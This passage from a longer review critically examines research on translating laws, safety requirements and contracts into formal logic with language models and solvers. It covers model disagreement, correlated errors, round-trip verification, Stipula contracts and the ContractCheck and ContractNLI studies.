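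Taken literally, the version with "and" would deny the exemption to a non-police user such as a photo library that labels lawfully acquired pictures, even though the article exempts "any labelling or filtering" of such data. A lawyer could therefore agree that SecureBio's system is illegal and still reject the formula behind that answer. The four-to-four split might also change on another attempt, because each model encoded the article only once. But the story still helps a reviewer find a disputed sentence in a long article.

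### A mistake that two models shared

Another story concerns the EU directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers only against terms they have not individually negotiated. Maria joins a gym, and the manager improvises a clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500. She has no chance to change it, and the gym can't prove that it negotiated the clause with her.

Kimi's encoding treats a term as not negotiated only if the business drafted it in advance *and* cannot prove it was negotiated. Under this encoding, Maria gets no protection because the manager made the clause up on the spot. The encodings by Claude and GLM-5.1 require only one of the two conditions. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's encoding is wrong, because the rule on burden of proof is a procedural safeguard, not an extra condition.

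GLM and Kimi also made the same mistake. Under the directive, a term drafted in advance always counts as not individually negotiated. Both models treated this case as the whole definition and left out other ways a term can fail to be individually negotiated, so comparing their encodings would not reveal the mistake.

Even GLM, which got the right answer, used doubtful reasoning to reach it. The directive's sentence on burden of proof covers "standard" terms, and an improvised clause is hardly standard. Maria's better argument is that she had no say in the clause.

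### The unverified matching

All these results depend on whether the language model matched the right conditions. Vernie and Grabmair ran three candidate models five times each on three provisions and chose Claude Opus 4.6, the only one whose matches were consistent on all three provisions. But a model can repeat the same mistake. They could not measure accuracy because no benchmark exists, and they expect two lawyers would match the conditions differently. When they inspected matches by hand, most looked right, although Claude had sometimes separated conditions that they thought belonged together.

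If the matcher wrongly pairs "requested erasure" with "objected to processing", the solver treats two different facts as one. It may then report a disagreement that doesn't exist or miss a real one. If the matcher overlooks a pair, the comparison omits those conditions.

Even with a perfect matcher, the method could miss an omission. Suppose one encoding of the swimming pool notice includes the season-ticket exception and another leaves it out. The exception has no counterpart in the other encoding, so the shared vocabulary contains only age, and the method seems bound to report that the two encodings agree. Running both complete programs on a 70-year-old with a season ticket would reveal the omission.

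The stories are also a weak point, because Claude wrote them and the researchers did not systematically check them against the solver's facts. The models that encoded the law were given only one article at a time, without official guidance, court decisions or definitions from elsewhere in the law. That context might have prevented some of their disagreements.

### Three people and the Copyright Act

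Human encoders also diverged in the Australian copyright experiment reported in *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023). The encoders were three legally trained research assistants in Queensland who had already worked together on encoding. In the first week, they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms and then separately encoded other parts of the Act.

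The table shows the average overlap between two coders, before and after the researchers standardised names and repaired rules that would not run.

| | Shared terms | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as written | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after cleaning | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, as written | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, after cleaning | 85% | 39% |

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* reports around 50% agreement in meaning for terms and 3% for rules when the coders worked alone. Those figures appear to be a mix-up, because they match the raw second-week results. The original cleaned figures for independent work are lower for terms and higher for rules.

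These percentages don't measure how often the encodings would decide a case differently. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, and the score counts this as a difference. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the disagreement rate of about half for pairs of language models.

Some of the differences affect the meaning. Section 40(2) lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether copying for research or study is fair. Two of the three coders wrote these as obligations. In the rules the article prints, only one coder included how substantial the copied part is.

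Other differences are harder to spot. One provision gives copyright owners control over the rental of sound recordings of their works, unless the work is a computer program. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right, and another wrote a general rule with an overriding exception. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound. But in the logic they describe, a rule applies only once all its conditions are established. If nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program, the version with the exception seems to grant the right and the other does not.

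The researchers caution against generalising from three people. Agreeing on a vocabulary first is also risky, because if the vocabulary omits a legal distinction, all the coders may omit it too.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long hoped to protect against errors by using independent versions of a program. In N-version programming, several teams work from one specification, and the system uses the output that most of their programs produce. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million.

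*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

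Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed on the same input.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately tend to go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed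 ambiguities. Students at different universities shared faults, so having the same teachers can't explain them all.

This was one small program written by students. The researchers showed that the reliability of N-version programming can't be calculated by multiplying failure rates, but they did not conclude that the method never works. Statutes also have difficult passages, and many are less clear than a specification that engineers have already corrected.

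### Are language models more independent?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

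The lower total, 429 against 1,255, does not show that the agents were more independent than the students, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or 20. Failures concentrated on a few inputs can therefore lower the total. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of all possible groups never failed.

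Using different models seems better than running one model repeatedly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

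*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another, about double the chance rate or more. More accurate models had more errors in common, so using better models may not make their errors more independent.

The same problem occurs with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Asking the same model again may not help either. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when models from two companies gave the same wrong answer, they tended to repeat it.

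None of these studies compares people and models on the same legal provisions, so they don't show which are more independent. But models learn from much of the same text, probably including the same legal commentary.

Suppose two encodings are each wrong on 10% of a set of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases and both are right on 81%. They therefore agree on 82% of cases, and 1/82 of their shared answers, or about 1.2%, are wrong. If instead each encoding is wrong on 60% of the cases the other gets wrong, both are wrong on 6% of cases and both are right on 86%, so 6/92 of their shared answers, or about 6.5%, are wrong. A shared answer is still more reliable than one from a single encoding, but by much less than if the errors were independent.

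Agreement between two answers should be stronger evidence when their errors have different sources, as in Jurayj and colleagues' tax experiment, where one of the two methods used a statute that people had encoded by hand.

### GDPR encodings that passed every check

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had people review encodings that AI checkers had already approved. One AI agent wrote a scenario, a rule for a GDPR article and the relevant facts. Four others scored the scenario, the form of the rule, the logic and the law from 0 to 100, and the first agent revised its work until the average score passed 70. An encoding could therefore score 0 for law and 100 for everything else and still pass with an average of 75.

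Of the 400 samples that passed, people selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then reviewed. Most failures came from abstraction choices (decisions about which distinctions to represent) rather than faulty logic.

In one case, a manufacturer hires an outside company to monitor its workers' health. The GDPR has an exception that lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose. The encoding applied that exception to the whole monitoring programme, so it also let the manufacturer's personnel department use workers' anxiety scores and medication records. The law requires a separate decision for each organisation and purpose, but the encoding could not distinguish between organisations or purposes.

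In another, a customer asks a company for a copy of her data to take to a competitor. The encoding made proof of identity a condition of having the right to that copy, so a customer whose check was still pending had no such right. Legally, she already has the right, and the check only determines when the company can safely release the data. Comparing several encodings would catch this error only if another model's encoding had separated having the right from passing the check.

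The agents also sometimes reached the expected answer without testing the rule. When that answer was "false", the agent responsible for the facts could supply none, so the rule had nothing to apply to and returned "false". The study doesn't report how many of the 120 cases were bad. The six reviewers looked at different samples, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed.

### Telecommunications rules and an incomplete answer key

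*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' output with an existing expert encoding of Australian rules on how phone and internet companies handle complaints. The encoding uses defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions, as well as rules that override one another. The researchers counted 52 rules in the expert encoding for the sections they tested, while an earlier team that used it had counted 36.

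One of the best results came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other sections of the same code. Of the 45 rules it wrote, 36 fully matched the expert's, a precision of 80%. Its recall, the share of the expert's rules that it found, was 69%. The models tested always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly, but had trouble connecting one part of the text with another. All of them are well behind the models of late 2026.

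For example, a company may close a complaint if the customer consents or if the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models correctly created a condition for compliance with each clause, but when they encoded those clauses, they wrote no rules that could make the conditions true. A company that had complied could therefore never show that it was allowed to close the complaint on that ground. Giving the models a list of terms they had already used made matters worse, because the models began using those terms where they did not belong.

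The answer key was also incomplete. Under the code, a company must explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The expert had encoded this duty only for customers unhappy with the timeframe, so when some models also wrote rules for customers who asked for urgent treatment, those rules were scored as mistakes.

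## Texas traffic and wildlife rules translated into logic and back

Experts need a lot of time to write an answer key, and the one that Horner and colleagues used had a gap. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a test that needs no answer key. A language model encodes a rule in logic, translates the encoding back into English, and then encodes that English. If a solver finds the two encodings equivalent, the rule passes.

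They tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code (on matters such as passing, signalling and speed limits) and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code (such as licences, bag limits and protected species). They ran both sets through each of two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

### Comparing the two encodings

A solver can compare two encodings only if they use the same terms. The team therefore wrote a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 terms, with a language model's help, and included it in every prompt. This avoids the unverified matching that Vernie and Grabmair depended on. But if the vocabulary lacks a concept, the model has to use a substitute, and the check detects this only if the model picks a different substitute the second time.

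A Texas rule on driving on the shoulder shows how the comparison works. Under Justia's *Section 545.058. Driving on Improved Shoulder* (2023), drivers may use the shoulder only for certain purposes, such as stopping or passing a disabled vehicle. The wording quoted in the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to driving on an improved shoulder* lifts this limit for an emergency vehicle responding to a call. For a vehicle v, let shoulder(v) mean that it is on the shoulder, listed(v) that it is there for a listed purpose, and emergency(v) that it is an emergency vehicle on a call. Leaving out the rule's other conditions, a faithful encoding is:

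A: (shoulder(v) ∧ ¬emergency(v)) → listed(v)

Suppose the model garbles the exception when it translates A back into English, and writes that emergency vehicles on a call may use the shoulder only for a listed purpose. The second encoding is then:

B: (shoulder(v) ∧ emergency(v)) → listed(v)

The solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false:

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

The solver finds a case in which an ambulance on a call uses the shoulder to overtake moving traffic, which A allows and B forbids. It therefore returns sat, and the rule fails the check. A result of unsat would have meant that the two formulas agree in every situation.

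After a failure, a language model acting as a judge receives the original rule, the first encoding, the English back-translation and the second encoding, and compares each one with the next. It stops at the first mismatch, here between A and the garbled English, and explains what went wrong. The encoding model then repairs that translation and redoes any that come after it. This cycle can run up to three times.

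### Agreement before and after repair

The team compared this procedure with two simpler ones. One repaired a randomly chosen translation, and the other redid all three from the original rule. The table shows the percentage of rules whose two encodings were equivalent.

| Rules and model | No repair | Random translation repaired | All three redone | Diagnosed translation repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
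| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 with Claude as judge | – | – | – | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 with Claude as judge | – | – | – | 94.7% |

(An earlier draft gives 66.2% in place of 67.1%, because it counts a rule for which GPT-5.2 produced no encoding.)

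Diagnosis worked well with Claude but badly with GPT-5.2, which placed the fault in the first encoding in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. Repairing the first encoding means redoing everything after it, so these repairs took more work than starting again and succeeded less often. Much of the problem came from the instruction to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When the team removed that instruction, those shares fell to 9% for traffic rules and 16% for wildlife rules.

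Nobody knows which of these distributions is closest to the truth. One of the researchers marked where the meaning was first lost in 11 rules that had failed in Claude's runs, without seeing the system's diagnosis. The researcher's answer matched the system's for seven of them. Using Claude to judge GPT-5.2's translations raised the agreement rates a lot, but that doesn't show that the encodings were right.

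The repairs may also have improved the encodings less than the table suggests. Only the first encoding would be used to apply the law, and repairing the back-translation or the second encoding leaves it unchanged. When Claude was both encoder and judge, it placed the fault in one of those later translations in about three-quarters of its diagnoses for traffic rules and two-thirds for wildlife rules. If such a diagnosis was correct, the first encoding was already sound and the repair only fixed a fault in the test. A wrong diagnosis may have led to a repair that let a bad encoding pass.

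The team could not repair 26 rules with any of its methods. Some of these rules mixed "and" with "or", or had a numerical limit that depended on another quantity. Others had exceptions, which the model turned into positive statements and then encoded the wrong way round, as in formula B.

### How the team measured changes in meaning

To test whether passing is meaningful, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each original rule with its back-translation using BART-large, a small language model. Their version was trained for natural language inference, or judging whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model scored each pair in both directions, and the researchers used fixed thresholds to sort the pairs into six categories. They counted two of these, "contradiction" and "unrelated", as drift.

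After diagnosis and repair, with each model acting as its own judge, the results were:

| Rules and model | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 12 of 128 (9.4%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 1.45 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 17 of 124 (13.7%) | 9 of 26 (34.6%) | 2.52 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 1.88 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 1.88 |

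Failing rules drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones, and the gap existed before any repairs. But some of the counts are so small that one fewer drifting rule among Claude's 22 failures would bring the 1.4 ratio below 1. Because far more rules passed than failed, someone who reviewed only the failures would have missed 57 of the 80 cases of drift.

The choice of measure also favours the result. The team counted only "contradiction" and "unrelated" as drift because only these two categories clearly separated failing rules from passing ones. If every category except "equivalent" had counted as a change in meaning, the rates across all the repair methods would have been only four percentage points apart, at 57.6% for passing rules and 61.6% for failing ones.

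BART-large is weak at comparing the meaning of statutes. It was trained on general English, and models of this kind tend to rate texts that share many words as equivalent. It may therefore miss a dropped "unless" clause, because the rule still shares most of its words with the original.

The labels for two of the other categories also appear to be swapped. Amrollahi and colleagues' earlier draft defines a back-translation as "strengthened" if it follows from the original but the original does not follow from it. That makes it logically weaker than the original, so "weakened" would be the natural label. The "strengthened" category was more common among passing rules (21.7%) than failing ones (15.5%). The team attributes this to wordy back-translations that look stricter than they are, but if the labels are swapped, some of these rules may have passed despite losing part of their content.

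A human check provides more reassuring evidence, though it is weak. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's encodings with the original rules without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a minor error, as did three of the 11 that failed, and none was seriously wrong. If passing had nothing to do with faithfulness, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about one time in five. The other eight that failed were faithful, so most of the failures in this sample were false alarms.

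### A dropped exception that passes

Now suppose the model makes its mistake in the first encoding, by leaving out the exception for emergency vehicles:

First encoding: shoulder(v) → listed(v)

Back-translation: "A vehicle may be on the shoulder only for a listed purpose."

Second encoding: shoulder(v) → listed(v)

The two encodings are identical, so the solver returns unsat and the rule passes. Under this encoding, the ambulance breaks the law when it overtakes traffic on its way to a call. In the earlier example, the first encoding was right but the rule failed.

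Amrollahi and colleagues concede that the check can't detect an omission that both encodings share. It can miss other errors too, because the model isn't given the original rule again after the first encoding. It writes the English from that encoding, then writes the second encoding from the English. If it does both accurately, the rule passes even if the first encoding says the opposite of the law. Better models should therefore produce fewer false alarms, but they will also more reliably copy an error from the first encoding into the second.

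The drift measure would probably not help. The formula without the exception entails the formula with it, but not the other way round. If BART-large found the same relation between the two English texts, it would put them in one of the one-way categories, which don't count as drift.

The check is good at catching encodings that are garbled or that the model can't translate consistently. For example, if the first encoding reverses an arrow and makes no practical sense, the model may write a sensible rule instead, and the second encoding will then differ from the first. The check may also catch an omitted exception if the model happens to restore it based on traffic law in its training data. But it will usually miss a misreading that is clear and plausible.

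Some exceptions are missing from the text the model is given. The traffic rules, including speed limits, come from chapter 545 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*. The permission for emergency vehicles to exceed those limits is in chapter 546, and it covers drivers who are, for example, going to a fire alarm but not those returning from one. The system encodes one rule at a time, so even a faithful encoding of a speed limit would make it illegal for any fire engine to speed. The researchers acknowledge this too, and suggest giving the model connected rules together.

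### Lessons from translation between languages

Translators met the same problem long before anyone applied back-translation to logic. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which looks for discrepancies in manuals for farm machinery, reviews the research. A program can mistranslate an idiom such as "tit for tat" and still return the original wording when it translates back, because it reverses its own mistake. In one study of 52 people who couldn't read the language they were translating into, seeing a back-translation made them more confident but didn't improve their translations. In a study with physicians, however, back-translation caught a critical error in instructions for a high-risk medicine more often than an automatic estimate of translation quality did.

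If a back-translator corrects mistakes, a bad encoding will look right to a person who reads only the English. Amrollahi and colleagues protect against this with a second encoding, which the solver compares with the uncorrected first one.

Comparing the original directly with the encoding seems to work better than a round trip. *claimcheck* cites a test on mathematical statements that a model had written in Lean and people had labelled as right or wrong. A model given both the original and the Lean version scored 0.85 on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The round trip scored 0.65.

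*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on 488 encodings of reasoning problems outside law. Of these, 184 differed in meaning from a reference encoding even though the solver gave the same verdict on both. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen equivalent encoding above a randomly chosen non-equivalent one, which guessing would do half the time. The round trip scored 57.8%. A model trained to read the problem and the encoding together scored 95%, although it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of labels. Some of the encodings counted as wrong may also have been reasonable readings, since a majority of three language models agreed with only about half of the "not equivalent" labels in a sample they reviewed.

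Comparing the encoding directly with the original could catch the missing ambulance, because nothing in the encoding corresponds to the words "emergency vehicle". *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) builds on this idea for statements about programs by checking in both directions that every clause is covered. But if the same model makes the comparison, it may repeat its misreading.

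### Dialysis requirements encoded five times

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) ran a round trip on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, and all passed. Their system, VERIMED, also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 encode each requirement five separate times, using a setting that makes its output more varied. A solver then compared the five encodings, which were not all equivalent for 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%).

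Two of the 12 concern air in the patient's blood. The limit is 0.2 mL of air when the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL when it is "200 to 400 mL/min". At exactly 200 mL/min, both limits seem to apply. Some encodings included the endpoint and others left it out, and the solver returned a flow of 200 as the case where they differed.

A round trip can easily miss this kind of ambiguity because a formula has to use either < or ≤, so the first encoding removes the ambiguity in the original wording. If that encoding uses ≤, the model can translate it into English as "less than or equal to 200", and the next encoding will use ≤ again. Encoding the original five times can reveal the ambiguity because the model may use < in some encodings and ≤ in others. Repeated encoding won't expose a misreading that the model makes every time, though comparing encodings by different models might.

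The solver also flagged two requirements as redundant, and one of them shows a different kind of mistake. That requirement tells the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein falls below a lower limit. Another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The solver treated this as a fact, so it concluded that the alarm could never be needed. Similarly, if a legal encoding states as a fact that nobody exceeds the speed limit, its rule for fining speeding drivers will never apply. Hall and Eiers keep redundant requirements and treat the redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look again.

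The researchers also planted a fault in each of the 64 requirements in turn, in one case reversing the machine's response to dialysis fluid that is too cold. None of the faults made the requirements contradict one another. VERIMED found 63 of the faults by comparing each faulty encoding with the original, but this comparison works only if someone already has an encoding they trust.

VERIMED also had the model rewrite the 12 ambiguous requirements until all five encodings agreed, and it succeeded on all 12. A flow of exactly 200 mL/min now gets the stricter limit of 0.2 mL. The original doesn't establish that this cautious choice is correct, so the system shows the new wording to the user for review. The review matters because another rewrite changed what the machine is supposed to do. The original has a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume", while the new version has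 it deliver the drug "at exactly the set rate" and doesn't mention the volume. An engineer who saw only that the five encodings agreed would not know that the volume option had been removed.

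## Confidentiality agreements and the assumptions contracts leave out

Programmers who encode a statute work from a finished text, but the parties to a contract can write it in a formal language from the start. Crafa, Laneve and Sartor point out in *Pacta sunt servanda* (2021) that modern legal systems let people make agreements in whatever form they prefer, including a programming language. If the contract is written as code, there is no separate legal text to mistranslate, though the code may still differ from what the parties thought they were agreeing to.

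### Contracts written as code

Financial contracts were an early candidate because traders build complicated ones out of simpler ones. Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, defined a small set of building blocks for such contracts, along with rules for calculating what the result is worth. In the notation of Peyton Jones and Eber, in *How to write a financial contract*, a later revision, "receive £100 on 13 February 2003" becomes roughly:

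when (at 13 Feb 2003) (scale 100 (one GBP))

Here "one GBP" pays a pound immediately, "scale" multiplies the payment by 100, and "when" delays it until the date. Other blocks swap the two parties' rights and duties, let the holder choose between two contracts, or end a contract once a condition becomes true.

Payments can also depend on anything both parties can measure, such as rainfall. A holiday resort that wants insurance against bad weather might buy a contract that pays $1,000 for every centimetre of rain over 7 cm. Peyton Jones and Eber encode this as:

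scale ((rainInCyprus − 7) × 1000) (one USD)

With 9 cm of rain, the resort receives $2,000. On a dry day, the formula gives −$7,000, so the resort would have to pay $7,000. The formula lacks a minimum of zero, much like the tax function without its $10,000 minimum.

Stipula, the language that Crafa and colleagues designed, is for more ordinary agreements such as rentals and licences. In one example, a customer pays for software in advance, tries it out, and gets the money back if the trial ends without a purchase. In condensed form, based on a version by Hähnle, Laneve and Veschetti (2025), in *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts*, the clause is:

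```
@Proposal Licensee: activate [payment] (payment == cost) {
    payment -o balance
    access_code -> Licensee
    now + trial_period >> @Trial {
        balance -o Licensee
        token -o Licensor
    } => @End
} => @Trial
```

The first line is a permission that lets only the licensee activate the trial, and only by paying the full cost while the contract is in the state "Proposal". Any action the current state doesn't offer is forbidden. The arrow `-o` moves an asset, such as money or the token that represents the licence, while `->` passes on information and leaves the original in place. The line beginning with "now" sets the deadline. If the contract is still in the state "Trial" when the period ends, the money and the token go back to their original owners. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) explains that duties work in a similar way. The program checks at a set time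 whether commitments have been met and penalises anyone who hasn't met theirs.

The rules of the Stipula language settle some legal questions. If a payment arrives at the exact moment of its deadline, Stipula processes the deadline first and refuses the payment. Parties who wrote "within 14 days" may have expected that payment to be accepted.

Other duties don't appear in the code. In the version by Crafa and colleagues, the licensee must not publish the results of the trial, and the licensor must answer questions within 10 hours. The program can't detect a breach of either duty, so the contract appoints an outside authority that can end the trial and award the money to one side. The code doesn't require the authority to find a breach first.

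### What proofs about Stipula contracts cover

Hähnle and colleagues translate Stipula contracts into Java and use KeY, a verification tool, to prove properties of them automatically. One such property is that nobody can duplicate or lose an asset, so the licence token always has exactly one owner. The access code is information, not an asset. The licensee still has the code after the trial, and the proof about assets doesn't establish that the code has stopped working.

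Another example in the paper shows how such a proof could miss an error. A farm deposits flour and a client buys it under a contract meant to last 365 days. The code sets the expiry at "now + 365", but the paper describes these numbers as minutes, which would end the contract after six hours and five minutes. The verifier would not catch this because the translation replaces each time limit with a true-or-false variable, and KeY checks both possibilities without using the number.

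The client also can't buy flour twice in a row unless the farm makes a deposit in between. Hähnle and colleagues designed the contract this way partly because their automatic proof method only handles contracts whose loops have no states in common, although a real client would probably want to buy whenever flour was in stock.

Researchers can also look for clauses that no sequence of events could trigger. This is useful in practice because, as *Decidability Problems for Micro-Stipula* (2025) notes, someone might refuse to sign a contract over a harsh clause that could never apply.

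### Contradictions in the sale of a pretzel bakery

Most business contracts are still in prose, and long ones pass through many drafts, so their clauses can contradict one another. Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues built ContractCheck to find such contradictions in share purchase agreements, the contracts for buying a company's shares (*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, 2025). A person picks standard text blocks that match the contract's clauses and fills in the names, dates and amounts. The tool then turns the blocks into formulas for an SMT solver.

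The paper's main example is an invented contract in which Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000, with the sale closing on day 28. To transfer the shares, Eva must own them, but the last clause has transferred them to a bank as security for her debts. The solver finds that these can't both be true, and the tool displays the two clauses side by side. The result is only a warning, because a lawyer may know a way around the conflict.

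The solver also found a way to carry out the contract as a whole, in which Chris pays on day 28, doesn't get the shares, and withdraws on day 29. A contract can therefore be free of contradictions in this sense and still fail to achieve its purpose.

A second problem is timing. Eva guarantees that the bakery can make 10,000 pretzels a day, and Chris has 14 days after closing to report that it can't. Eva then has 28 days to fix the problem and another 14 to pay compensation. If Chris reports the problem on day 29, compensation can fall due on day 71, but in the encoding his claims expire on day 70.

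This contradiction depends on when the expiry period starts, which the contract doesn't specify. The clause reads only, "Claims of §3 expire after 42 business days." Khoja and colleagues count the days from closing. If the period starts when Chris reports the problem, Eva's 28 and 14 days add up to exactly 42, and the contradiction disappears. The solver exposed this ambiguity only because the encoders happened to choose the reading that produces a contradiction.

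The contract and its encoding differ in other ways too:

| | Contract | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation per 100 missing pretzels | €100 | €1,000 |
| Time to fix the problem or pay | Business days | Days |
| Start of the 42 days | Not stated | Closing |

If the bakery could make only 8,000 pretzels a day, Chris would be owed €2,000 under the contract but €20,000 under the encoding. A check for contradictions can't find this error, because either amount is consistent with the other clauses. Khoja and colleagues consider mismatches between contract and encoding unlikely, because the lawyers on their team reviewed how the tool translates each type of claim. But that review would not catch a wrong number in a particular contract.

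They also tested the tool on a realistic template of about 11,300 words, in German and English, which they translated into blocks by hand. They planted five errors, and the tool found them all, taking at most 0.03 seconds per query. In one, compensation had to be at least €20,000, but another clause capped the seller's total liability at 1% of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000, so no compensation could ever be paid. The test shows that a solver can find contradictions between distant clauses once someone has encoded them correctly. It doesn't show how many errors real contracts contain, or how many the hand translation would hide.

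### What a confidentiality clause strictly entails

ContractCheck looks for clauses that can't be true together. A company reviewing its signed confidentiality agreements is more likely to ask whether one guarantees something specific, such as a limit on how the other side may use its information. *Know Your Limits* tested language models on this kind of question using ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each item pairs a passage from an agreement with a statement about it.

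The researchers relabelled part of the dataset using the solver's strict test. Under this test, a statement H is entailed by a passage P if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, contradicted if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, and neutral otherwise.

One passage requires the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement is that the recipient shall not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept that the one follows from the other. In logic, for every purpose p, the two are:

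Passage: use(p) → disclosed_for(p)

Statement: use(p) → stated(p)

Suppose a manufacturer sends drawings to a supplier to get a quote, and the supplier uses them only to prepare the quote. If the agreement never mentions quotes, the supplier has complied with the passage, but the statement is false. The correct label is therefore "neutral". The statement follows only with the added assumption that the agreement states the purpose of every disclosure, written disclosed_for(p) → stated(p).

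Gaps like this are common. The researchers moved 71 items from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral", but only 18 out of "neutral". The totals imply that 210 items were originally labelled "entailed", so about a third of them failed the strict test.

Such a test is hard to apply consistently. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The researchers ruled that this does not entail that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information, because one must assume that speaking is a way of disclosing. Yet they accepted that it entails that confidential information may include *recorded* information. That also takes an assumption, since the quoted passage doesn't mention "confidential information".

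Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.627. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. The annotators disagreed mostly about whether an item was entailed or neutral, and a logician made the final decision.

The sample sizes also don't match, since the paper reports relabelling 400 items but the totals add up to 500. The researchers then added reworded statements that supplied or avoided the missing assumptions, bringing the dataset to 610. The accuracy figures probably come from all 610, because the paper gives a score of 48% for always choosing the most common label, and the 295 neutral items are 48% of 610. If so, the researchers wrote about 110 of the test statements themselves.

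### Formal answers without a solver

The researchers compared several ways of using each model. In the first column below, the model reads the text and answers directly. In the other two, it first translates the passage and the statement into formulas, and then either the model or the Z3 solver gives the answer. None of these models is among the best of late 2026.

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons over the formulas | Solver decides |
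|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

*Know Your Limits* concludes that formal structure improves accuracy. However, the gain was large only for Claude, and two of the five models did slightly worse with formulas than without them. All five scored higher when they gave the answer themselves than when the solver gave it.

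Even that comparison is uncertain for Claude. A breakdown of the solver's wrong answers adds up to only 12%, which would put its accuracy at 88%, above the model's 83.0%. The table implies a 25.5% error rate, which the paper also gives as the share of cases in which Claude's code had errors. The two measures may have been mixed up.

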